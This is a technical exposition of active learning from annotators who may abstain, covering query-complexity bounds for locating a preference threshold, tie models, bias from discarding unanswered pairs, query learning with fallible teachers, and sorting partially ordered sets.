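After 100 batches, the annotator has answered about 25 more queries at 0.75 than at 0.5, a difference of roughly five standard deviations. The content of the answers is much weaker evidence. Of the 30 answers at 0.75, about 19 or 20 favour the longer reply and 10 or 11 favour the shorter one, a difference of less than two standard deviations. The learner can drop everything above 0.75 using the abstentions alone.

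The learner next queries 0.1875, 0.375 and 0.5625, where the answer rates are about 26%, 8% and 11%. The large difference between the first two rates lets the learner drop everything below 0.1875. Each round leaves three quarters of the interval, so after 14 rounds the interval is shorter than 0.02 and its midpoint is within 0.01 of θ*.

Dropping a quarter of the interval at a time is slower than halving it, but it avoids the many repeated queries that binary search needs when θ* is close to the midpoint. At least one of the two quarter points is at least a quarter of the interval away from θ*, so the learner never has to resolve a comparison at a point much closer than that.

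The learner runs its tests after every batch, and an ordinary significance test repeated indefinitely would eventually give a false positive. Yan and colleagues therefore use a threshold that grows like √(n ln ln n) after n batches, slightly faster than the typical random fluctuation of √n. This keeps the probability of ever passing a test by chance below a fixed limit. Under monotonicity alone, if the search stops, its estimate is within ε of θ* with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The search might never stop, for example if all answers are coin flips and the abstention rate is the same everywhere.

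The test for answer counts also accounts for their variance. Suppose the annotator answers 2% of queries at one point and 1% at another. A test that assumed the largest possible variance would need on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000, queries to detect the difference. But counts of rare events vary little, so a test that measures the variance needs only on the order of 1/0.01, or 100. Measuring the variance doesn't similarly reduce the queries needed to compare the content of the answers, because the variance is high near the boundary, where the annotator chooses each option about half the time.

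### How many queries the search needs

These are the bounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Annotator | Queries that suffice | Queries that some such annotator requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone, within the rate limits | ε^(−2β) / f(ε/2) | ε^(−2β) / f(ε) |
| Monotone and steep | 1 / f(ε/2) | ε^(−α), if f(Δ) = Δ^α and α ≤ 2 |

The general bound reflects how many queries the learner needs at distance ε from the boundary. There, answers favour the better option by about ε^β, so the learner needs about ε^(−2β) answers to detect the difference. The annotator answers only a fraction f(ε) of queries, so the learner has to ask about ε^(−2β)/f(ε). If the abstention rate is steep, the learner can use the answer counts instead of the answers themselves, which removes the factor ε^(−2β).

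For f(Δ) = Δ, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the general bound is 10⁴ × 10² = 10⁶ queries, and the steep bound is 10². These figures compare growth rates and do not predict totals, because Yan and colleagues left the constants in their tests unspecified and ran no experiments. In the last round of the example, the annotator answers less than 2% of queries at each of the three points, so collecting 20 answers at one of them would take over a thousand queries.

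The 2015 paper had shown that about ε^(−α−2β) queries suffice when f(Δ) = Δ^α, which matches the general bound. Its algorithm required α and β as inputs and handled only a single threshold. The 2016 algorithm requires none of the annotator's parameters as input, and it automatically uses fewer queries if the abstention rate is steep.

The general bound cannot be improved without a stronger condition. Yan and colleagues prove this by constructing two annotators, one with a boundary at 0 and the other at t. At every point, the two annotators are equally likely to abstain, and above t their answers have the same distribution, so the learner can only tell them apart by their answers below t. There, both answer with probability f(t), and their chances of choosing the longer reply differ by at most about C·t^β. Telling them apart therefore takes on the order of 1/(f(t)·t^(2β)) queries.

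Yan (2019) proves in *Algorithms for Query-Efficient Active Learning* that a learner can match this bound while discarding abstentions. The learner starts with a grid of equally weighted candidate thresholds spaced ε apart. It queries the point that divides the weight in half, repeats the query until it gets an answer, and then moves weight towards the candidates that agree with the answer. The annotator may hardly ever answer at a grid point that falls almost exactly on θ*, so the learner runs the search on three grids, slightly offset from one another. In at least two of the grids, every point is ε/6 or more from θ*, and the learner returns a value on which two searches agree. Unlike the 2016 algorithm, this one needs to know C and β.

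If the abstention rate is steep, the learner can do the reverse and ignore which option the annotator chose. The steep bound doesn't depend on β and holds even if every answer is a coin flip. The learner can then locate the boundary by counting answers, but can't tell from the counts which option the annotator prefers on each side. In the length example, the learner already knows that the annotator prefers the longer reply above θ*.

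Setting f to 1 in the general bound gives the corresponding figures for forced choice. When an annotator with f(Δ) = Δ^α and C = 1 has to answer every query, the lean in their answers stays at Δ^β if forced answers lean as much as voluntary ones, but shrinks to Δ^(α+β) if the annotator flips a coin whenever they would have abstained.

| Format | Order of queries | α = β = 1, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
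| Forced choice, coin flips instead of abstentions | ε^(−2α−2β) | 10⁸ |
| Abstention allowed, learner discards abstentions | ε^(−α−2β) | 10⁶ |
| Forced choice, same lean as voluntary answers | ε^(−2β) | 10⁴ |
| Abstention allowed, learner counts abstentions | ε^(−α) | 10² |

In this example, forced choice needs 10,000 times as many queries if forced answers are coin flips as it does if they are weak signals. Letting annotators abstain and discarding the abstentions needs a hundredth as many queries as collecting coin flips, but a hundred times as many as collecting weak signals. A developer who plans to discard abstentions should therefore offer an abstain button only if forced answers would be coin flips. Counting the abstentions needs fewer queries than any of these options, provided that the abstention rate really is steep.

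### Boundaries that depend on several features

Suppose an annotator tolerates longer replies to harder questions. The threshold θ* is then a curve that gives the benefit needed to justify a longer reply at each level of difficulty. With d features, it becomes a surface whose height depends on the other d − 1 features.

Yan and colleagues extend their search to surfaces by running it many times. The learner fixes the other features at a grid of values, searches for the threshold at each one, and joins the results with polynomials. A smoother surface needs fewer grid points. If γ measures its smoothness (roughly, how many derivatives it has), the grid needs about ε^(−1/γ) values per feature. This multiplies the number of queries by

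$$\varepsilon^{-(d-1)/\gamma}$$

along with a further factor of d. The error is now the average vertical distance between the estimated and true surfaces. The lower bounds contain the same power of ε, so a different algorithm could not avoid it for surfaces of this kind.

With γ = 2 and ε = 0.01, each additional feature multiplies the number of queries by 10. Going from one feature to two raises it from 10² to 10³ under the steepness condition and from 10⁶ to 10⁷ in general. With five features, the numbers are 10⁶ and 10¹⁰. The reviewer who questioned the steepness condition also objected to this exponential growth, noting that the number of examples needed in standard learning models typically grows linearly with the dimension.

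The comparison is a little unfair because the standard results usually concern simpler boundaries. A linear reward has a flat boundary, which d suitably placed points determine in d dimensions. The learner could therefore avoid the exponential factor by running d threshold searches, each accurate to within about ε/d. It would still need to create pairs with any combination of features.

The search also needs independent responses when it repeats a query. An annotator who remembers the previous response may repeat it, so a learner would probably have to use different pairs with the same features or ask different people. Asking different people can remove the steepness, since their boundaries may differ. Suppose each person's answer rate is f(Δ) = Δ, but their boundaries are spread evenly between 0.40 and 0.50. At 0.45, the average distance from a person's boundary is 0.025, so the group answers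 2.5% of queries. The pooled answer rate never falls to zero, and counting answers loses its advantage once the search interval is narrower than the spread of boundaries.

### Missing answers and random answers

Abstentions can help even if they contain no information about the boundary, because a missing answer does less damage than a random one. Information theory gives a simple comparison. Suppose an annotator who never errs fails to answer a fraction p of queries, wherever the learner asks. The capacity of this channel, the most information that a query can provide on average, is 1 − p bits. If coin flips replace the missing answers, half of them are right by luck and the flip rate is p/2. The capacity is then

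$$1-h(p/2),\qquad h(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

where h is the binary entropy, the uncertainty in a yes-or-no outcome with probability q.

At p = 0.9, the capacity is 0.1 bits per query with missing answers and about 0.007 bits with random ones. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) explains why capacity is the natural measure for this problem. Finding one of n positions requires log₂ n bits, so the target number of queries is log₂ n divided by the capacity. The error-free search for θ* collected six bits in six queries. Collecting six bits takes about 60 queries if 90% of answers are missing and about 830 if 90% are random.

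The learner needs fewer queries when answers are missing than when they are replaced by coin flips, because it can identify the missing ones. It can wait for a real answer and treat it as correct. With coin flips, it can't distinguish the real answers from the random ones, so it has to average over all of them. If only a small share q of answers is real, capacity is q bits per query when the rest are missing but only about 0.72q² when the rest are random.

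The difference between q and q² also appears in the search for a boundary. Yan and colleagues compare an annotator who abstains with probability 1 − Δ^α and never errs with one who answers at random with the same probability. The learner needs about ε^(−α) queries with the abstaining annotator and about ε^(−2α) with the guessing one, or roughly 10² and 10⁴ when α = 1 and ε = 0.01. The learner can achieve the lower figure without counting abstentions, because every answer is correct and it only has to wait for one.

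Yan and colleagues conclude that learning with abstentions is easier than learning with noisy labels because abstentions, unlike wrong labels, cannot mislead the learner. This is true if annotators would otherwise flip a coin whenever they abstain, but not for errors in general. An annotator who answers every query and is right three quarters of the time provides about 0.19 bits per query, as much as an infallible annotator who abstains 81% of the time. If people who would abstain still lean moderately toward one answer, forcing them to choose can therefore give the learner more information than letting them abstain.

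### Tie models only improve the constant

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson tie models both fail the steepness condition for any finite b or ν. The condition requires that an annotator never pick a side on exactly equal pairs, but under both models the annotator sometimes does. Under Rao–Kupper, the annotator picks a side on two thirds of these pairs when b = ln 2 and on 24% when b = 2. Yan and colleagues do not check whether tie models satisfy the condition, but the failure follows from the models' formulas.

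They do satisfy monotonicity and the rate limits. The answer rate never falls below a positive constant, and the margin by which answers favor the correct side is proportional to distance from the boundary, so β = 1. The general bound is therefore about 1/ε² queries, the same rate as for forced choice.

No choice of queries can improve this rate. Suppose the utility gap is k(x − θ*), where k converts distances in x into utility. A response then gives k² times as much information about θ* as about the gap. A Rao–Kupper response is a coarse report of the perceived gap, so its information about the true gap cannot exceed the 1/3 that an exact report would give. Therefore n responses give at most nk²/3 information about θ*, and reaching a standard error of ε takes at least 3/(k²ε²) queries. In Davidson's model, the limit on information about the gap is 1/4 per response.

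The constant still matters. If the annotator's forced answers are right 95% of the time at a distance of 0.3 from θ*, then k is about 9.8 under the weak-signal account. With the same k throughout, and with the learner asking at the most informative distances, a standard error of 0.01 takes roughly this many queries:

| Response model | b = ln 2 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, weak signal | 415 | 415 |
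| Ties allowed | 350 | 410 |
| Forced choice, coin flip | 525 | 1,070 |

Any finer scale that reports the same perceived gap would still need at least 310.

Coin flips add fewer answers in this table than they would if the learner asked only about equal pairs. For b = 2, asking only at θ* would take about 2,350 forced answers. It is better to ask near the two edges of the indifference band, where the annotator starts to have a preference often enough for forced answers to change quickly. The band is symmetric in this model, so the learner can find θ* as the midpoint between the edges without knowing b. Compared with this strategy, a tie button reduces the number of answers needed by less than a factor of three, however wide the band is.

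So even if people answer at random on close comparisons, a learner can locate the boundary from comparisons that are slightly less close. This requires the abstention band to be symmetric around the boundary. If the annotator needs a larger gap to declare a preference for the longer reply than for the shorter one, the band's midpoint will be in the wrong place, and more queries won't correct it.

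Cutting the standard error to 0.001 multiplies every figure in the table by 100. For an annotator with the steep answer rate f(Δ) = Δ, the same improvement multiplies the number of queries by only about 10.

### Where the extra information comes from

Fisher information shows why steep abstention breaks the 1/ε² rate. Suppose the annotator answers with probability f(Δ) = Δ^α, and the learner records only whether they answer. The information about θ* from one query is

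$$I(\Delta)=\frac{f'(\Delta)^2}{f(\Delta)\,(1-f(\Delta))}=\frac{\alpha^2\Delta^{\alpha-2}}{1-\Delta^{\alpha}}$$

which is close to α²Δ^(α−2) for small Δ. If α is less than 2, this grows without limit as the learner approaches the boundary. With α = 1, it is about 101 at a distance of 0.01 and 1,001 at a distance of 0.001.

An annotator who hardly ever answers can still be very informative, because a given number of answers determines the distance to the boundary to within a given percentage. With α = 1, the annotator answers 1% of queries at a distance of 0.01. Collecting 25 answers takes about 2,500 queries and gives the answer rate, and therefore the distance, to within about 20%, which is 0.002 in distance. Closer to the boundary, 25 answers still give the distance to within about 20%, which is a smaller absolute error.

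To reach a standard error of ε, the learner needs total information of about 1/ε². Queries at a distance of around ε each supply about ε^(α−2), so it needs about

$$\frac{\varepsilon^{-2}}{\varepsilon^{\alpha-2}}=\varepsilon^{-\alpha}$$

of them. The learner can't ask at such a small distance until it has roughly located θ*, but the earlier rounds of the search do this at little extra cost. Each round is cheaper than the next, because the annotator answers more often when the interval is wide, so the last few rounds account for most of the total.

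The lower bound of Yan and colleagues rests on the same quantity. They consider annotators whose boundaries are ε apart and show that, for α up to 2, one response to any query provides evidence of order at most ε^α for telling them apart. At α = 2, the information per query is bounded and the number of queries returns to 1/ε². For larger α, the annotator abstains over such a wide region that queries near θ* provide almost no information. A learner that knew f would then do better to ask farther away, where each query still provides a fixed amount of information and about 1/ε² queries suffice.

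Real annotators could have a steep abstention rate if they saw utility gaps exactly but varied in how large a gap they required before choosing. For example, if the required gap is equally likely to correspond to any distance between 0 and 1, the annotator answers at distance Δ with probability Δ and never picks the wrong side. In the Rao–Kupper model, by contrast, the required gap is fixed and the annotator's perception of utility gaps is noisy.

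People probably have some of both kinds of variation. Their answer rate would then fall steeply as the pair gets closer, but level off once the gap is comparable to the noise in their perception. Counting abstentions would speed up the search until that point, and the 1/ε² rate would apply after it. A developer could check for this by plotting the answer rate against distance for increasingly close pairs. The distance at which the curve flattens is roughly the smallest error the fast search can reach.

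### Later work on the 1/ε² barrier

Yan's thesis keeps the exponents of the 2016 paper. Later theorems about abstention in active learning mostly concern classifiers that abstain, rather than annotators. For example, *Active Learning for Binary Classification with Abstention* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds for classifiers that incur a fixed penalty for each abstention or have a limit on how often they may abstain.

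This line of work takes a different approach to the same barrier, which *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* traces to a 2006 argument by Matti Kääriäinen. If an annotator chooses A with probability either ½ + ε or ½ − ε, finding out which takes on the order of 1/ε² answers, however the queries are chosen.

Nikita Puchkin and Nikita Zhivotovskiy showed in 2021 that a learner can in general avoid needing this many queries if its classifier may abstain on the hard cases, for a penalty slightly smaller than that of a random guess. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* made the approach computationally practical, and *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents the same results. The learner needs fewer queries because it leaves close cases undecided, so the approach does not help if it has to locate θ*. The annotator's abstentions can help it locate θ* at a better rate than 1/ε²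 only if abstention becomes nearly certain at the boundary.

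## When abstentions say nothing about the boundary

A search that counts abstentions relies on the annotator abstaining because a pair is close. Abstentions caused by tiredness, an unpleasant topic or an unfamiliar language may only slow the learner down, or they may lead it to the wrong answer.

### Abstention at random

Suppose an annotator abstains on a fraction p of queries, regardless of which pair is shown. To collect as many answers as it would from an annotator who never abstains, the learner must make 1/(1 − p) times as many queries, which is 1.43 times as many at p = 0.3 and ten times as many at p = 0.9. The abstentions contribute nothing to the Fisher information because their probability doesn't depend on the utility gap.

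Yan and colleagues' search still works with this annotator. The annotator answers at the same rate at all three query points, so the tests that compare these rates rarely pass, and the learner instead shrinks the interval using the content of the answers. Their general bound contains the same factor of 1/(1 − p), because a constant abstention rate of p means f = 1 − p.

If the annotator flips a coin when not allowed to abstain, forcing an answer requires even more queries. Near the boundary, the learner would need about 1/(1 − p)² times as many, or 2.04 times as many at p = 0.3.

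### Abstention that follows topic, length or language

Both replies in a pair usually answer the same prompt, so they share its topic and language. A topic can make an annotator abstain without making the two replies any closer in utility. These abstentions look random to a learner that observes only x if topic is unrelated to x, but they can mislead the learner about where the boundary is if topic and x are correlated.

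Take the length example again, with θ* at 0.45 and a flip rate of ½(1 − Δ). Suppose that longer answers add the most benefit on medical questions, which the annotator prefers to avoid, so that the abstention rate equals x. The search of Yan and colleagues would probably go like this:

| Round | Interval | Answer rates at the three query points | Learner drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 75%, 50%, 25% | everything below 0.25 |
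| 2 | 0.25 to 1 | 56%, 38%, 19% | everything below 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.44 to 1 | 42%, 28%, 14% | everything below 0.58 |

In each round, the drop in the answer rate is a clearer signal than how strongly the answers favor one option, so the learner moves towards the medical questions. It discards θ* in the third round, and the final error is then at least 0.12 no matter how many more queries it makes.

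This annotator breaks the monotonicity condition because they abstain more often at 0.75 than at 0.5, which is closer to the boundary. A learner that used only the answers would still find θ*, since the annotator answers 55% of queries there. It would avoid this error but lose the faster rate that steep abstention allows.

### Annotators with different boundaries

Pooling annotators whose boundaries differ doesn't only remove the steepness. It can also flatten the peak in abstentions or move it to the wrong place. Suppose half the annotators have a boundary at 0.2 and the other half at 0.8. The pooled abstention rate depends on the shape of the individual answer rate f:

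| Individual answer rate | Pooled abstention at 0.2 and 0.8 | Pooled abstention at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| √Δ | 61% | 45% |
| Δ | 70% | 70% |
| Δ² | 82% | 91% |

With f(Δ) = √Δ, abstentions peak at each of the two boundaries. With f(Δ) = Δ, the abstention rate is exactly 70% everywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, so abstention counts can't be used to locate a boundary within that range. With f(Δ) = Δ², abstentions peak at 0.5, where no annotator has a boundary. A learner that records who gave each response can avoid the problem by running a separate search for each annotator, but it then needs enough queries for every search.

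### When asking again doesn't help

Repeating a query helps if abstention is fresh, meaning that the annotator decides anew each time. If abstention is persistent, an annotator who abstains on a pair once will always abstain on it, so repeating the query doesn't help. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) explain in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that persistence is the harder case because a learner can always make fresh responses persistent by storing the first one and reusing it, but can't do the reverse.

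Yan and colleagues assume fresh abstention. When abstention is persistent, a learner can ask about similar pairs instead, but how well this works depends on which pairs are missing. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 pairs, evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and the annotator will never answer 30% of them. If those pairs are scattered at random, the learner can use a nearby pair, and the average distance between adjacent answerable pairs only grows from 0.001 to 0.0014. If they are all the pairs between 0.3 and 0.6, and θ* lies in that range, the learner can establish only that it lies there, and guessing the middle leaves an error of up to 0.15.

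### Filling gaps from related answers

In query learning, a branch of learning theory, the learner tries to identify a hidden rule exactly. In a membership query, the learner asks whether one example satisfies the rule. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete rule and receives either confirmation or a counterexample. The learner could get counterexamples by using the proposed rule to predict a stream of cases and finding out which predictions are wrong.

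Much of the work on missing answers concerns rules called monotone DNF formulas. For example, an annotator might approve a reply if it is accurate and cites sources, or if it is short and polite. This rule has two terms and four features. It is monotone because adding a feature never turns approval into disapproval, so one answer often determines the answers to several other queries. A threshold rule is also monotone, since an annotator who prefers the longer reply at x = 0.6 also prefers it at 0.7.

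*Randomly Fallible Teachers*, by Angluin and Slonim, assumes that the annotator abstains on each example with probability p, independently of the others, and that repeating a query doesn't change the response. All other answers are correct, as are the responses to equivalence queries. The learner starts from an example that satisfies the rule and removes features one at a time, asking whether the rule still holds. If the annotator never abstained, the learner would continue until it could remove no more features, and those left would form one of the rule's terms.

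An abstention can hide the next step, so the learner also tries removing up to d features at once. If there is no term within d removals, at least 2^(d+1) − 2 of the examples it tries must satisfy the rule, and the learner gets stuck only if the annotator abstains on all of them. The probability of getting stuck at any point on the way down is at most

$$\frac{p^{\,2^{d+1}-2}}{1-p}$$

For p = 0.5, setting d to 1 keeps this at one half, so the learner needs at most two attempts per term on average. The learner also adds unanswered examples to its proposed rule as guesses, then uses counterexamples to remove the wrong ones.

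For a rule with m terms and n features, the expected number of queries is of order mn² when p is at most one half. Without membership queries, the same task takes exponentially many. As p approaches 1, the exponent of n in Angluin and Slonim's bound grows. Bshouty and Eiron's *Learning Monotone DNF from a Teacher That Almost Does Not Answer* (2002) avoids that growth with an algorithm that needs about (mn/(1 − p))² queries. *Learning k-term DNF Formulas with an Incomplete Oracle* extends the approach to some rules that are not monotone.

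These results depend on abstentions being random. Angluin and Slonim point out that an adversary who chooses where the annotator abstains can force exponentially many queries, even if the annotator abstains on only a quarter of the examples. The adversary makes the annotator abstain whenever two particular features are both present. If every term of the rule contains both features, the learner can't learn anything about the rest of the rule from membership queries. An annotator who avoids a whole topic could have the same effect, so the abstention rate alone is a poor predictor of how many more queries the learner will need.

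Angluin and colleagues study how many extra queries a learner needs when an adversary chooses a few abstentions. With n features and ℓ abstentions, the learner can find a rule with a single term using at most nℓ + n + 1 membership queries. For 20 features, this limit rises from 21 queries with no abstentions to 221 with ten. Some of the increase is unavoidable, because an adversary who may abstain on 21 well-chosen examples can force the learner to make at least 189 other queries. The learner's final rule may classify the unanswered examples either way, which makes sense if they are borderline cases whose classification doesn't matter.

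Part of the motivation was an earlier failure by Lang and Baum, who had tried to teach a program to recognise handwritten digits by having people label images the program chose. It often chose blurs halfway between two digits, such as a 5 and a 7, and people labelled them very inconsistently. This fits the coin-flip account of forced answers, but a weak signal would also produce inconsistent labels.

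Abstentions can also follow a logical pattern. In *Learning from a Consistently Ignorant Teacher* (Frazier, Goldman and colleagues, 1994), the annotator must answer any query whose answer follows from the answers they would give to other queries. The learner has to reproduce the annotator's abstentions as well as their answers. For instance, an annotator who knows only that θ* is between 0.4 and 0.5 answers every query outside that range and abstains inside it. Two binary searches can find the edges, with about twice as many queries as finding one threshold takes, but no number of queries to this annotator will locate θ* between them. The paper shows that monotone DNF formulas and multidimensional boxes remain learnable in this setting. Some other classes become harder to learn. For example, sets of Horn clauses (rules of the form "if these features, then that one") become as hard to learn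 as general DNF formulas.

In *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997) consider an annotator who may answer wrongly near the boundary, a setting closer to forced choice. They assume that typical examples don't come from this region, so a learner can predict most cases well without resolving it. Under this assumption, they show how to learn several kinds of monotone DNF formula and regions bounded by two flat surfaces. Their methods don't locate the boundary precisely, as a search for θ* must.

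### Predicting where the annotator will abstain

A learner can be trained to predict abstentions if they depend on features it observes. *Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2017) does this for a fixed pool of examples and a fixed number of queries, assuming that abstention is persistent. Its learner fits one model of the labels and another of the abstention rate. An answer updates both, but an abstention updates only the abstention model, so it does not change the estimated boundary.

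Let r̃ be the estimated probability that the annotator abstains on an example, and let p_y be the estimated probability of label y if they answer. The learner asks about the example with the highest value of

$$1-\tilde r^{\,2}-(1-\tilde r)^2\sum_y p_y^2$$

This score treats abstention as an extra label. It is the probability that two independent random guesses at the response, both drawn from the learner's current estimates, would differ. When the two labels are equally likely, the score is 0.50 if the annotator is certain to answer. It peaks at 0.67 when r̃, the estimated probability of abstention, is one third, returns to 0.50 at two thirds and falls to zero when abstention is certain.

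So the rule avoids near-certain abstentions but favours uncertain ones. An example whose label the learner can already predict with 90% confidence scores 0.55 if r̃ is 0.45, which beats an evenly balanced example that the annotator is certain to answer, because the rule gives as much weight to learning where the annotator abstains as to learning the labels. A second, more cautious rule counts abstention as a response and chooses the example whose most likely response has the lowest probability.

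Nguyen and colleagues prove that each rule achieves more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value possible with the same number of queries, the first on average and the second in the worst case. The value is the share of possible labellings and abstention patterns that the responses rule out, weighted by how likely the learner initially thought each one was. It doesn't measure accuracy, and the guarantee isn't very informative for long searches, because the value can't exceed 1 and two independent queries, each with two equally likely responses, already bring it to 0.75.

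The experiments are more informative. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*, trained classifiers to tell which of two newsgroups a post came from, and compared accuracy over the first 300 queries. The baselines were random selection and ordinary active learning, which picks the post with the least certain label and ignores abstention. Simulated annotators abstained in three ways:

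| Posts on which the annotator abstains | Abstention percentages at which both new rules beat the baselines |
|---|---|
| Off-topic, from other newsgroups | above 40% |
| Easy, far from the boundary | above about 50% |
| Hard, near the boundary | 20% to 40% |

The off-topic test most closely resembles an annotator who avoids certain subjects. The learner saves queries by skipping posts that will go unanswered, but it benefits only if it saves more queries than it uses to learn which posts those are. When abstentions were rare, the advantage shrank on easy posts too.

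Hard posts limit all the active methods because the annotator won't answer the most useful queries. Outside the 20% to 40% range, none did much better than random selection. These abstentions mark the boundary, but the learner can't use them because it assumes that abstentions are independent of labels. That assumption holds in the off-topic test but not in the hard-post test. The weak results are therefore not evidence against methods that learn from abstentions near the boundary.

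Nguyen and colleagues also gave both rules an abstention model trained on the annotator's actual behaviour across the whole training set. With this model, the rules beat all the other methods on hard posts at every percentage. A real learner wouldn't have this information at the start, but it could build a similar model from the same annotator's earlier work.

### What discarding abstentions does to the data

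A developer who simply discards unanswered pairs changes the mix of pairs that remain. Suppose an annotator sees 500 everyday pairs and 500 medical ones:

| | Everyday | Medical | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the annotator prefers the longer reply | 200 (40%) | 400 (80%) | 600 (60%) |
| Abstention rate | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Pairs answered | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Answers favouring the longer reply | 160 | 80 | 240 (48%) |

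The annotator prefers the longer reply in 60% of all pairs but in only 48% of those they answer. Every answer is correct and, within each topic, abstention is unrelated to preference. The bias arises entirely because medical pairs make up half of all pairs but only a fifth of those answered. Collecting more data in the same way would make the 48% estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

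If the developer knows each pair's topic, they can correct this by weighting each answer by the inverse of its topic's answer rate. Everyday answers get a weight of 1.25 and medical ones a weight of 5. The weighted total is 200 + 400 = 600 out of 1,000, which restores the correct 60%. But the estimate depends heavily on the 100 medical answers, so it is about as precise as one based on 320 answers from an unbiased sample, even though it uses 500.

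A reward model that learns a separate preference for each topic would avoid the bias, though it would still have little medical data. A simpler model's fit is a compromise between topics. As Pukdee and colleagues showed, training finds the fit that is best on average over the pairs in the data, so discarding the abstentions shifts the compromise towards everyday questions.

Weighting fails if abstention is related to preference within a topic. Suppose the annotator still answers 100 medical pairs, but the medical pairs they abstain on are mostly ones where they would prefer the short reply. Those preferences are under-represented among the medical answers, and giving the answers more weight doesn't correct this.

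### Checks for a data collector

The most direct way to check whether abstention depends on closeness is to compare abstention rates on close and clear pairs, with utility gaps estimated from other annotators' answers. With 200 pairs of each kind, rates of 40% and 20% differ by about 4.5 standard errors, so a modest sample is enough to detect such a difference. The other annotators should have similar preferences, so that an even split among them indicates a close pair.

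Closeness may be correlated with topic, length or language, so the collector should also compare abstention rates across these features among pairs with similar gaps. If the rates differ widely, the learner needs to model the features or ignore the abstentions when locating the boundary. All of these comparisons are best done separately for each annotator before pooling.

Answers can also show that a peak in the abstention rate is misleading. Suppose the failed search above ended at 0.8. If 0.8 were the boundary, most answers at 0.7 would favour the short reply, but 62.5% of them would favour the longer one. The majority vote among about 40 answers would show this with 95% reliability. Collecting them would take about 135 queries, because the annotator answers only 30% of the time at 0.7.

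To find out whether abstention is persistent, the collector can repeat some of the unanswered queries after a delay. If the overall abstention rate is 30% and abstention is fresh and equally likely on every pair, the annotator will abstain again on about 30% of the repeated queries. If abstention is persistent, they will abstain again on nearly all of them. Intermediate figures are harder to interpret, because fresh abstention can be more common on some pairs than on others. For example, if the rate of fresh abstention is 10% on half the pairs and 50% on the other half, the overall rate is still 30%, but the annotator will abstain again on about 43% of the repeated queries.

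Before discarding abstentions, the collector can send a random sample of the unanswered pairs to other annotators with similar preferences. Suppose these annotators prefer the longer reply in 80% of the medical pairs that the first annotator answered. If they also prefer it in about 80% of the medical pairs the first annotator left unanswered, weighting by topic is probably safe. If the figure is closer to 50%, abstention is related to preference within the topic, and the collector will need answers to more of the unanswered pairs.

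## Ranking items when some pairs cannot be compared

To rank n items, such as a thousand candidate replies to one prompt, the learner has to place each item relative to all the others, whereas locating a boundary means finding one threshold. An annotator may truthfully answer that two items are incomparable. Here that answer is a fact about the pair, which the learner has to record like any other.

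### Partial orders and width

Suppose an annotator judges replies on accuracy and kindness, and calls one reply better only if it is ahead on both. An accurate but blunt reply and a kinder but less accurate one are incomparable. The annotator's judgments form a partial order, in which "better than" is transitive but some pairs have no order. A chain is a set of items in which every pair is comparable. The width w of a partial order is the size of its largest set of mutually incomparable items. An ordinary ranking is a single chain, so its width is 1.

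If the width is unbounded, sorting the items (finding the relation between every pair) can take all n(n − 1)/2 queries. Suppose the annotator has answered "incomparable" to every query so far and one pair remains. The earlier answers don't rule out a preference between those two items, so the learner has to ask about them.

A bound on the width helps because any w + 1 items then include a comparable pair, and comparable pairs allow inferences. If A beats B and B beats C, the learner knows that A beats C without asking. By Dilworth's theorem, the items can also be divided into w chains, and the learner can use binary search on a chain.

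### Sorting with a bounded width

In 1988, Ulrich Faigle and György Turán described a learner that adds one reply at a time to a growing partial order. In each chain, it runs one binary search for the lowest reply that beats the new one and another for the highest reply that the new one beats. The replies between these two are incomparable to the new one. With 1,000 replies in ten chains of 100, placing the last reply takes up to about 140 queries. For n replies in w chains, the total number of queries is of order wn·log(n/w).

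In *Sorting and Selection in Posets* (partially ordered sets), Daskalakis, Karp and colleagues (2007) reduced the number of queries to order n(w + log n). They noticed that ordinary binary search halves the number of possible positions for a new item, even when some positions are far more likely than others. If the items form w separate chains of equal size, for instance, a random pair has a probability of about 1 − 1/w of being incomparable, so most answers are predictable and give little information.

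Their algorithm, EntropySort, weights each place by the number of complete partial orders that would still be possible if the reply went there. It then halves the total weight at each step. A place that holds half the weight takes at most 4 queries to find, while one that holds a thousandth takes at most 20. A search is therefore long only when its result eliminates most of the remaining possibilities, and this can't happen very often before a single order is left. Adding up the searches gives a limit of

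$$2n\log_2 n+8wn+2w\log_2 w$$

queries.

A counting argument gives the matching lower bound. Each query has three possible answers, so q queries can distinguish at most 3^q partial orders. The number of partial orders on n items with width at most w is roughly n!·4^(n(w−1)), and its logarithm is of order n log n + wn as long as w is small compared with n/log n. So no algorithm can improve on EntropySort's query count by more than a constant factor.

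The constant is large, however. For n = 1,000 and w = 10, there are 499,500 pairs and n(w + log₂ n) is about 20,000, but the explicit limit is about 100,000. For n = 1,000, the limit is lower than the number of pairs only when w is below about 60.

EntropySort also has to count the remaining partial orders before each search, and Daskalakis and colleagues give no efficient way to do so. Their version of merge sort is practical to run but may need more queries, up to 2wn·log₂(n/w), or about 133,000 in this example.

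### Finding only the best replies

A developer may need only the replies that no other reply beats. Daskalakis and colleagues find these with at most wn queries. (They look for minimal elements, which is the same problem with the order reversed.) The learner keeps a list of unbeaten candidates, which never has more than w members, and compares each new reply with every candidate on the list. Taking the replies and the candidates in random order reduces the expected number of queries to about (w + 1)n/2, because a losing reply is usually beaten before it has been compared with the whole list.

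In *The Randomized Query Complexity of Finding Minimal Elements in Bounded-Width Posets*, Fan, Zou and colleagues (2026) proved that no randomized algorithm that always finds the right answer can do appreciably better when n is large and w is fixed. The previous lower bound was smaller by a factor that approaches 2 for large w. Their proof assigns each reply at random to one of w separate chains. Every reply except the best in its chain must lose at least once, which takes about n queries. The learner must also work out which replies belong to which chain. For any two chains, its queries must link all their members, and each new link is equally likely to join replies from the same chain or from different ones. About (w − 1)n/2 queries therefore return "incomparable".

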